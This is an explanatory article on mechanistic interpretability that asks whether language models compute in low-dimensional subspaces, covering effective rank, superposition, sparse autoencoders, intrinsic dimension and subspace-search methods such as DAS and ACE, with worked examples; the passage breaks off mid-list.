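# Do neural networks compute in low-dimensional subspaces, and does that help us interpret them?

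## What does it mean for a network's computation to be low-dimensional?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose how it learns, and the learning process then sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a prediction. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to answer a question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such methods by studying the inside of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

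Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size. At any one point in its computation, a modern model holds a list of thousands of numbers for each piece of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the volume of the space of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they see no way to search it unless it splits into parts that people can understand one by one. If each number is sorted only into "low" or "high", three numbers allow 8 combinations, while 4,096 numbers allow a 1,234-digit number of combinations. Interpretation would be far easier if only a few dimensions mattered, but "the computation is low-dimensional" can mean several different things, and telling them apart takes a little geometry.

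### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of d numbers called its embedding. Each list passes through a series of layers that each change it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and d = 4,096, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces almost 15 million numbers, even if we count only one activation per token at each layer.

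Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Each block takes the current activation as input and adds its output back to it. The activation at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a shared channel that the blocks read from and write to.

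Layers only read from the stream and add to it, so rotating the whole space and rotating the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. We therefore have no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 17 of the 4,096, to mean anything by itself. Layers can also keep different pieces of information separate by writing them to different parts of the space. A single attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention block, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions.

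### Directions, subspaces and projection

Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, d numbers fix a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a line, given by a vector of length one. The dot product of a point and a direction, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, is how far the point lies along that direction. Two directions are perpendicular if their dot product is zero.

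A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a set of directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions in that set. A line through the origin has rank 1, and a plane through the origin has rank 2. A single direction can have a nonzero component along every coordinate, so a low-dimensional subspace can involve many neurons. For example, a rank-1 subspace of Qwen3-8B's activations can involve all 4,096 coordinates.

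Projection keeps the part of an activation that lies inside a subspace and discards the rest. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, write the operation as

h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here h is the activation and μ is its average over a body of ordinary text. U is a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying a vector of d numbers by the transpose, Uᵀ, gives its k coordinates along those columns, and multiplying the coordinates by U gives a vector of d numbers again.

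For example, let d = 3 and k = 1, with h = (5, 1, 4) and μ = (1, 2, 3), and let the single column of U be u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

- Subtract the average: h − μ = (4, −1, 1).
- Take the dot product with u: 8/3 − 1/3 + 2/3 = 3.
- Go 3 units along u: 3u = (2, 1, 2).
- Add the average back: (3, 3, 5).

The result still has three numbers, but only the coordinate 3 depends on the input text, because u is the same for every input. The discarded part is (4, −1, 1) − (2, 1, 2) = (2, −2, −1), which is perpendicular to u.

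### Retention, ablation and patching

In a retention test, researchers replace the activation at one layer with its projection onto the k-dimensional subspace, at every token, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model still does the task, the k retained coordinates carried enough information for it.

An ablation test instead removes the part inside the subspace and keeps the rest. It replaces UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In the example, the activation becomes (1, 2, 3) + (2, −2, −1) = (3, 0, 2). Both tests replace the removed part with its average rather than with zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning in a network.

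Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value from another run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. The experimenter then checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts share the same language and grammar, so patching picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching a subspace overwrites only the coordinates inside it. If the coordinate along u is 3 in the current run and −3 in the saved one, the patch moves the activation by −6u, from (5, 1, 4) to (1, −1, 0).

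These tests determine whether a subspace is sufficient or necessary for a task. It is sufficient if keeping only that subspace preserves performance, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) defines the terms in nearly the same way. A subspace can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose a network has to answer yes or no, and an early layer stores the answer as +1 or −1 along a direction a and again along a perpendicular direction b. A later layer adds the two coordinates and answers yes if the sum is positive. Yes and no are equally common, so replacing a coordinate with its average sets it to zero. If we keep only a, the sum still has the right sign, so a is sufficient. If we remove only a, the copy along b still gives the right sign, so a is not necessary. The same holds for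 b. If we remove both, the sum is always zero and the network is right only half the time. The number of dimensions the task uses therefore depends on whether we count how many are enough to perform it, which is one, or how many we must remove to break it, which is two.

In the opposite case, a and b hold two independent yes-or-no facts, and the task is to judge whether the facts agree. With only one of the coordinates, the network can only guess, so each direction is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two cases to OR and AND gates, and they note that transformers do contain OR-like arrangements, in which a backup attention head takes over when another head fails.

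The full space passes both tests trivially, so a pass is informative only when the rank is small. A pass is also specific to the prompts tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention supports a claim about its average effect on those prompts, but does not by itself show that one has found *the* mechanism. A pass is specific to a layer too, because a small sufficient subspace limits what has to go through that layer, but not how much computation the layers before and after it do.

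### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers often describe what an activation contains in terms of features, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural", but "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively favour the last. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for a subspace, regardless of what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) attributes some of the confusion to the use of "feature" for both a property of the input and the part of the model that represents it. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and "feature direction" for the vector that represents it.

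Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each weight f is the strength of one feature. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. Reading a feature by taking the dot product of h with its direction then also picks up part of the features that overlap with it, which Shi and colleagues call interference. For example, take three feature directions of unit length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a network that sets negative readings to zero recovers the features exactly. If two are active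 at strength 1, their readings shrink to 1/2 each, and if all three are, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition works as long as few features are active together.

Superposition and perpendicular subspaces can coexist. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, describe a three-dimensional space where three mutually exclusive features share a horizontal plane and two others share the vertical line. Mutually exclusive features are common in language. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". A low-dimensional subspace may therefore hold many features.

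A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. Bricken and colleagues' version rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, the vectors d₁, d₂ and so on form a learned dictionary of directions, and each strength f(x) is zero or positive. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary can be much longer than d. Methods that merely reduce the number of dimensions cannot match this, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain, because they never return more directions than the space has dimensions. The same review warns that SAE reconstructions leave out part of the activation, and that the method assumes features to be directions in the first place.

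### Four claims that sound alike

With these terms in hand, "low-dimensional" splits into four claims.

- Activations occupy few dimensions. Over all kinds of text, the activations at a layer vary mostly within a small subspace. The usual measure is effective rank, a count of dimensions based on how evenly the variation spreads over directions.
- A single task depends on few dimensions. At some layer, a small subspace is sufficient for the task, or necessary, or both. Researchers have several search methods for finding one.
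- Few features are active at a time. Each activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, with a different few for each input.
- Training changes the weights in few directions. The difference between a weight matrix before and after training has low rank. The fine-tuning method LoRA imposes such a low-rank update by design.

None of these, as researchers measure them, implies another. A model with 4,096 dimensions could have 2,048 tasks, each depending on its own plane at right angles to all the others. Each task would depend on only two dimensions, but together they would fill the space. Conversely, if the activations at a layer never left a 50-dimensional subspace, no task could depend on more than 50 dimensions at that layer. But effective rank depends on how much the activations vary in each direction, and the directions that vary most may not be the ones that matter to a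 task. If two coordinates range between −100 and 100 while fifty others range between −1 and 1, the first two account for 99.75% of the variance, but a task that uses the other fifty still depends on fifty dimensions.

Sparsity is also different from low dimensionality. If a model has 4,096 perpendicular features and exactly one is active at a time, its activations are as sparse as possible but still span 4,096 dimensions. The same can happen within one task. A model that recalls capital cities might use one feature per country, so that each question activates a single feature, but a fixed subspace that holds all of them at right angles needs nearly 200 dimensions. Conversely, a task may use ten features that are all active on every input, which is low-dimensional but not sparse. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes the total number of features, the average number active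 at once and the number that the network represents.

The claim about training concerns the change in the weights, and a low-rank change doesn't make the resulting weights or activations low-dimensional. A rank-1 update, for example, reads the activation along one direction and adds a multiple of another to the output, but the original matrix still contributes as many dimensions and active features as before. A low-rank final matrix doesn't imply a low-rank change either. If training turns a random matrix of rank 4,096 into one of rank 2, the final matrix's output fills two dimensions, but the difference between the two matrices has a rank of at least 4,094. *Subspace Networks* (2025) shows that if all the matrices that write to the residual stream share a small subspace, everything they add to the stream lies in that subspace. This result rests on an assumption about the weights themselves,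 not the change in them.

The four claims would help us interpret a model in different ways. If activations as a whole filled only a few dozen dimensions, we could hope to interpret every dimension and leave nothing out. If single tasks depend on few dimensions, we know where to look for a given behaviour, and perhaps where to monitor or alter it, but each new behaviour needs a new search and the rest of the space remains uninterpreted. Sparse features offer a short explanation for each input, but they require a very long dictionary, and somebody has to interpret and check every entry. Low-rank updates would help with the narrower job of finding out what fine-tuning did to a model, which could succeed even if we don't understand the original model.

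## How much of the available space do a model's activations fill?

The first of the four claims is that a layer's activations occupy few dimensions across all kinds of text. To test it, researchers run a model on a large body of text, record the activations at one layer, and examine how they spread out. For models with 4,096 dimensions, estimates of how many the activations occupy range from about ten to more than 3,600. Most of this disagreement arises because researchers count different things and use different text.

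### Ways of counting dimensions

Subtracting the average from n activations of one layer and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix with d columns. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives d perpendicular directions, called principal components. The activations vary most along the first, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each component has a singular value σ proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it, so σ² is proportional to the variance.

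Effective rank turns the singular values into shares and measures how even the shares are:

pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If all d singular values are equal, the effective rank is d. If only one is above zero, it is 1.

Suppose there are four directions with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the sum in the exponent is 1.21, and the effective rank is about 3.4 out of 4. But the variances are 16, 4, 1 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 16/22, or 73%, of the variance. Other common measures give different counts for the same four singular values.

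| Measure | Definition | Count for 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | total variance divided by the largest variance | 1.4 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.8 |
| 90% cutoff | components needed to hold 90% of the variance | 2 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ) | 3.4 |
| 99% cutoff | components needed to hold 99% of the variance | 4 |

The gap can be much wider in a large space. Suppose d = 4,096, with 30 singular values of 16 and the rest equal to 1. Thirty components then hold 65% of the variance, which suggests low dimensionality, and the effective rank is about 3,400, or 83% of the space. Both are correct descriptions of the same activations. Effective rank can also mislead by being too low. If one singular value is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are 1, the effective rank falls to about 1,300, although the activations still vary equally along 4,095 directions.

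### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures the effective rank of three kinds of activation: what an attention block adds to the residual stream, what an MLP block adds, and the stream after the layer. It uses 10 million activations of each kind, collected mostly from a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers, and compares models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

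Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of d, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, the effective rank was about 2,520 for attention outputs and 3,610 for the residual stream. The estimate for attention outputs varied little between samples, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 across five separate draws of 10 million outputs.

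Further measurements by the same team, all from middle layers, include some exceptions.

| Model | Text | d | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | mixed | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M | mixed | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | mixed | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B | mixed | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
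| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B | code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention outputs. Code is a narrow kind of text, which may explain the result on code but not the one on mixed text. As in the example above, a few directions with very large singular values could produce either result, so a low effective rank doesn't show that the rest of the stream is empty. Even the lowest effective rank here is close to a thousand, which is far too many dimensions to interpret one at a time without further structure.

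The directions that vary most may not be the ones the model uses, so Wang and colleagues also ran a form of retention test on Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only the leading principal components of an activation and measured how well the model still predicted text, where 0% is its performance with the activation set to zero and 100% is its normal performance. Recovering 99% required 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream (almost 3,970 of 4,096). The test adds directions in order of variance, so a better choice of directions might need fewer. But it shows that low-variance directions contribute to the model's predictions, at least in the residual stream.

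### Why attention outputs have lower rank

Each attention block in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads that produce 128 numbers each. The block joins these into a vector z of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, multiplies z by an output matrix, W^O, and adds the result to the residual stream. The heads' outputs could in principle fill the whole 4,096-dimensional space.

To find out where the lost dimensions go, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the output along any direction e into two factors. Let v = W^O e, and let v̂ be the same vector scaled to length one. Then

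variance along e = (variance of z along v̂) × (length of v)²

The first factor depends on what the heads produce and the second on the output matrix. If z varies equally in two directions, but W^O preserves one and shrinks the other to a tenth, the output variances differ by a factor of 100. The variance of the output mostly follows that of z along the strongest directions, while most of the decline along the weakest comes from W^O. The team's intuitive explanation is that heads write to overlapping subspaces. For example, two heads that share ten directions together cover 246 dimensions instead of 256.

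A single attention block therefore writes mainly to a lower-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The stream can still fill many more dimensions than any one block's output, because it sums the outputs of all earlier blocks.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

The low rank of attention outputs matters for SAEs, whose dictionaries often contain dead features. Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time, on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between 55% and 76% of the features were dead on attention outputs, compared with at most 8% on the residual stream.

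SAE training usually starts from random directions. On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has 19% of its squared length inside any given 768-dimensional subspace, so most of it lies outside the subspace where attention outputs vary most. In an SAE with 32,768 features and 50 active at a time, projecting the starting directions onto the 768 leading principal components before training cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. An existing method, which adds a training penalty to revive dead features, left about 55.

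With a million features, the new starting directions and SparseAdam together cut the share of dead features from 87% to under 1%. The new directions alone still left many features dead at that size. SparseAdam is an optimiser that updates a feature only on inputs where it is active, whereas an ordinary optimiser keeps applying outdated updates to inactive features.

The team says that low rank correlates with dead features but that the cause is unresolved, and its figures suggest that other factors matter too. With 32 features active at a time, 46% of the features for the residual stream at layer 15 were dead, against 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks were nearly the same (3,611 and 3,634). The remedy produced more usable features and a more accurate reconstruction, but it did not make individual features clearer. In a blind rating of 50 features from each kind of SAE, 17 of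 the new ones and 18 of the old ones received the top score for consistency.

### Why some studies report far smaller counts

*Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) found that 30 principal components hold 40–90% of the variance in the residual streams of six models, most of which have around 5,000 dimensions. The prompts covered six word tasks, such as giving an antonym or naming a country's capital, with 200 prompts per task. Each prompt had five solved examples and a question, all in the same "Q:" and "A:" format.

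These figures are compatible with an effective rank of 80% or more, as the example with 30 large singular values shows. The prompts also make a low count more likely, because the same few layout tokens recur in every prompt and the words between them come from a narrow range. Code, dialogue and French novels would make the activations vary in ways that a list of capitals doesn't. Lee and Vijayan also pooled the activations from all layers, so some of the variance may reflect differences between layers rather than between inputs.

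Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) report an even smaller count in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, with effective ranks of 57 to 63 at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, and 116 to 139 at three layers of Qwen2.5-3B, where d = 2,048. They conclude that the vast majority of the space is "semantically inert". But they measured these ranks on 200 prompts, which is too few to reveal thousands of dimensions.

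Once their average is subtracted, n activations span at most n − 1 dimensions, because the centred vectors add up to zero and each one is therefore minus the sum of the others. Two centred activations span at most a line, and three span at most a plane. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts give a rank of at most 199, and at least 3,897 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions will look empty even if the model uses all of them equally.

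The reported ranks are below 199, so the sample size is not the only thing limiting them. Venkatesh and Kurapath define "effective rank" as the number of singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01, instead of using the entropy formula. This count depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing the next layer's weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged but could raise the count. They also acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the directions without variation are the ones that don't affect the model's output. A direction that stays constant over 200 prompts may strongly affect the output on another prompt.

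### A test on single texts

In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (2024), the LessWrong user tailcalled tested how many dimensions Llama-3-8B needs to process one short text, a paragraph about the meaning of life that the model had written. tailcalled collected the activations from every layer and token, found their leading directions, and allowed each layer to add to the residual stream only within the first n of them. The model's probability for the text reached its normal level at n = 1,886, or 46% of the 4,096 dimensions.

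This count also has an upper limit, because the text's roughly 70 tokens give about 2,300 activations across 32 layers, and these cannot span more than 2,300 dimensions. The figure of 1,886 may therefore depend as much on the length of the text as on the model. When the restricted model wrote new text, it stayed on the subject of happiness but its grammar broke down ("to find happy. We is the meaning of life"), so the retained subspace did not preserve the model's general ability to write.

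A search for directions specific to particular topics found none. The subspaces of pairs of texts overlapped almost exactly as much as chance predicts. For example, two texts that each use half the dimensions should share about a quarter of all dimensions. Across 1,291 texts that the model generated without a prompt, even the least-used direction appeared in about half. Most of these texts were maths problems, so a direction used only for cooking, say, should have appeared rarely.

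The author calls this "kind of a null result" from a few days' work and warns that a slight change of method might reverse it. The analysis pools all the layers, ranks directions by variance instead of their effect on the output, and treats each direction as either used or unused. The author offers three possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish: superposition makes the model use every dimension, directions mean different things at different layers, or the model relies on general methods that apply to all texts.

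### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

All the measures so far are linear, meaning they count the straight directions needed to describe the activations. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with nonlinear measures, which allow the points to lie near a curved surface and estimate its dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, from the distances between neighbours. A tangled wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because you can specify any position along it with one number, but it needs all three dimensions of the room. A wire in a 4,096-dimensional space can bend through all 4,096 dimensions.

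One common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly around each location on a surface of dimension D, then

probability that r₂/r₁ ≤ μ = 1 − μ^(−D)

In D dimensions, the median ratio of the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour to the distance to its nearest is 2^(1/D). On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, while in ten dimensions it is only about 7% farther. The estimator finds the D that best fits the observed ratios.

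*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong et al., 2024) applied both kinds of measure to the same activations, taken from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights given 17-word sequences. The intrinsic dimension was around 10 at every model size, while the number of components needed for 99% of the variance was around 1,000 and grew in proportion to d. Wider models thus spread their activations over more linear dimensions without adding degrees of freedom. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22 in six models, or 1–3% of d.

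Intrinsic dimension also changes from layer to layer. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five models with d = 4,096 on short extracts from books, websites and encyclopedias. Intrinsic dimension peaked between roughly layers 7 and 20 of 32 in four of the models, and later in the fifth. The peak was absent in untrained models and much smaller when the words were in random order. It coincided with the layers where simple classifiers first became good at detecting scrambled or incoherent sentences, so the extra dimensions probably reflect the model's analysis of the text.

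Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall in intrinsic dimension in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The pattern was clearest in MLP outputs, while the residual stream changed more smoothly. On many tasks, the right answer could be read off just after the peak. Across models and tasks, the intrinsic dimension mostly stayed between 5 and 37, while d ranged from 768 to 4,096. They stress that the link with accuracy is a correlation and that the estimators are noisy.

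Linear counts follow a less uniform pattern. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured effective rank on 16 million tokens in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. The rank rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers, held steady for the next three fifths and fell in the last fifth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the components needed for a given share of the variance and found that the trend in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma was the opposite of that in GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia.

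Activations with an intrinsic dimension of 10 may need more than ten directions to pass a retention test, because they can lie on a curved surface that a flat ten-dimensional subspace can't follow. Nobody has identified the ten quantities that vary along that surface, and because the estimate is local, the quantities may differ from one region to another. Sparse features could explain why the intrinsic dimension is low even though the activations need many directions. If each activation is a sum of about ten features from a list of thousands, close neighbours differ only in the strengths of those ten features. Activations in different regions use different features, so together the activations fill the space.

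### What happens when dimensions are removed

If most dimensions were superfluous, engineers could delete them to make models cheaper. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training. When several computers each process part of a long text, they must send one another their keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to choose which tokens to read and what to copy from them. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the team measured a stable rank of about 0.1% of the maximum for keys and 0.5% for values. Stable rank divides the vectors' total squared length by the part along the single largest direction, so it gives the lowest count in the table above. The team's formula also doesn't subtract the average, which can lower the count further.

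Ramasinghe and colleagues then trained models with up to about a billion weights to send compressed keys and values, and cut the traffic by over 95% without slowing learning. The compression works because the model learns its weights and the subspace together. They argue that fixing one subspace in advance could keep training from reaching the best weights, so their method also rotates the subspace slightly for each chunk of text. Their result shows that a model can learn to communicate through few dimensions, but not that ordinary finished models already do. In finished models, tests suggest that removing dimensions from the whole stream harms performance. Wang and colleagues had to keep nearly 97% of the dimensions at a single layer, and tailcalled got broken grammar after removing about half.

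A specific use of the stream can need far fewer dimensions. Lombardo and colleagues cite earlier work on "lenses", learned linear maps that adjust an activation from an early or middle layer so that the model's final step can turn it into a next-token prediction. Adjustments with a rank of only 3–10% of d worked about as well as unrestricted ones. This means only that a linear map can extract the next-token information from a small part of the activation. As Lombardo and colleagues point out, it does not make the activation itself low-rank.

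## How do researchers find the subspace a task depends on?

A layer with thousands of dimensions contains infinitely many subspaces of any given rank, and most of them are irrelevant to a particular task. When Schiffman kept only random subspaces of 32 and 35 dimensions at two points in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers were no better than guesses, and removing those subspaces changed nothing. Researchers therefore need a way to search for the relevant subspace, and four methods cover most of the range of approaches: principal component analysis (PCA), distributed alignment search (DAS), algorithmic core extraction (ACE) and the minimal viable subspace method (MVS). They optimise different things, so they can return different subspaces for the same task at the same layer.

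The direction in which a layer's activations vary most can be irrelevant to the task. For example, suppose a layer has only two coordinates, x and y, and four equally common inputs give the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Both coordinates average zero, x has a variance of 100, and y has a variance of 1. If the rest of the network ignores x and outputs y, the task depends on only one direction, the y-axis.

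### Principal component analysis

Researchers can run PCA using only the activations from a set of task prompts. They keep the first k principal components, which span the k-dimensional subspace that preserves the most of the activations' squared length under projection. A single decomposition gives this subspace for every k.

PCA doesn't use the model's output, so it finds the right subspace only if the task happens to use the directions with the most variance. In the example, the first component is x, which has 99% of the variance. Removing x doesn't change the output, and keeping only x makes the output 0 for every input.

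Real activations can be even more lopsided. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that one coordinate of Qwen3-8B's residual stream holds 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, so PCA would rank it first. Much of this variance comes from the first token of the text, where the coordinate takes enormous values. Yet at later layers they found small subspaces that reproduced the model's answers and overlapped with this coordinate no more than expected by chance.

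### A case from brain recordings

Neuroscientists often use a language model's activations to predict the brain activity of people who hear the same words. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) asked how many dimensions of the activations this prediction requires. They used electrode recordings from nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast and three people watching the film *Cars 2*, plus brain scans of eight people listening to stories. The activations came from several layers of models including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B.

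Their method, reduced-rank regression, picks directions for their value in prediction. Let X hold one activation per word and Y the recorded responses.

1. Fit a matrix W so that XW comes close to Y, with a penalty on large weights.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of the predictions XW and keep the k response patterns that account for most of the predicted activity, as the columns of Vₖ.
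3. Compute WVₖ, whose columns are the activation directions that produce those patterns.
4. Project the activations onto these directions, fit a new prediction, and score it on recordings left out of the fitting.

On the podcast data, 20 dimensions on average were enough to bring the score within 1% of its maximum, while principal components generally needed hundreds. Across all three datasets, 1–3% of the dimensions were enough, and a small subspace often predicted better than the full activation, probably because the other dimensions added mostly noise.

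Twenty dimensions are enough to match the model to the brain recordings, but the model itself may use many more. Paris and Finn point out that the recordings may be too coarse to reveal a larger overlap. A GPT-2 with random weights also needed few dimensions, so learning can't fully explain the low number. The method can also select a direction because of a mere correlation. For example, the loudness of the speech was easier to predict from the chosen subspace than from principal components, although the models had seen only a transcript.

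### Distributed alignment search

The other three methods use the model's own output as the target. DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, also requires a guess about how the model computes that output. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then looks for its variables inside the network, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

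The proposal is a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of adding two-digit numbers with a variable for the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry of 1, and 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. If we run the program on 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0, it returns 32. If a subspace of the network holds the carry, patching its value from the second prompt into the first should make the network output 32 too. This is a demanding test because 32 isn't the correct answer to either sum.

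DAS trains the subspace to make such predictions come true:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a size k.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations, b from the prompt to be changed and s from the other.
3. Rotate b and s with a d × d matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the rotated b with those of the rotated s, and rotate the result back.
4. Run the remaining layers and compute the loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the answer that the causal model predicts.
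5. Adjust R to lower the loss, leave the model's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs of prompts.

If U holds the k chosen directions as columns, step 3 replaces b with b + UUᵀ(s − b). The search returns the subspace and its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that give the predicted answer.

The rotation matters because a variable may not line up with any single neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a two-neuron network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It answers "true" when the sum of its neurons exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should change the answer to "true", but copying only the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". This happens because the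 network stores its inputs along axes tilted 20 degrees from the neuron axes. Patching along the tilted axis for the first input gives a sum of 1.88, so the network correctly answers "true".

The search takes a lot of compute. For a model with d = 4,096, the rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million entries, and DAS needs a separate run for each subspace size k. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which avoids the separate runs by learning the size along with the rotation. Each variable gets a soft boundary that includes some coordinates fully and others partly, and the boundary sharpens during training until every coordinate is either in or out.

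They used DAS to compare four explanations of how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, decides whether a price lies within a given range. The two explanations in which the model compares the price with the limits of the range reached accuracies of at least 85%, which is the model's own accuracy on the task. The other two, which involved the midpoint of the range or the range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%, compared with 60% for a random rotation. DAS can rank explanations, but only those that researchers have already proposed.

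A middling score can also mean that an explanation holds for only some inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a small GPT-2 had learned to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found an early site for the final answer with 78% accuracy. On most of the inputs where the patches worked, A and B were not both true, so the answer was the same as C, and a subspace that tracked only C would have looked like one that tracked the answer. High scores can mislead too, because a search this flexible can find a subspace that has more effect when patched than it has in the intact model.

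### Algorithmic core extraction

In Schiffman's ACE, the researcher chooses a number that measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the network favours "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". The method then searches for directions along which activations both vary across inputs and affect that number. It doesn't require a causal model.

Researchers measure the effect using gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is a vector of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the output changes as one coordinate of the activation increases. For N inputs and one output, the procedure is as follows.

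1. Subtract the average from the activations and stack them as the rows of an N × d matrix H.
2. Stack the gradients as the rows of a second N × d matrix, J. With K outputs, J has NK rows.
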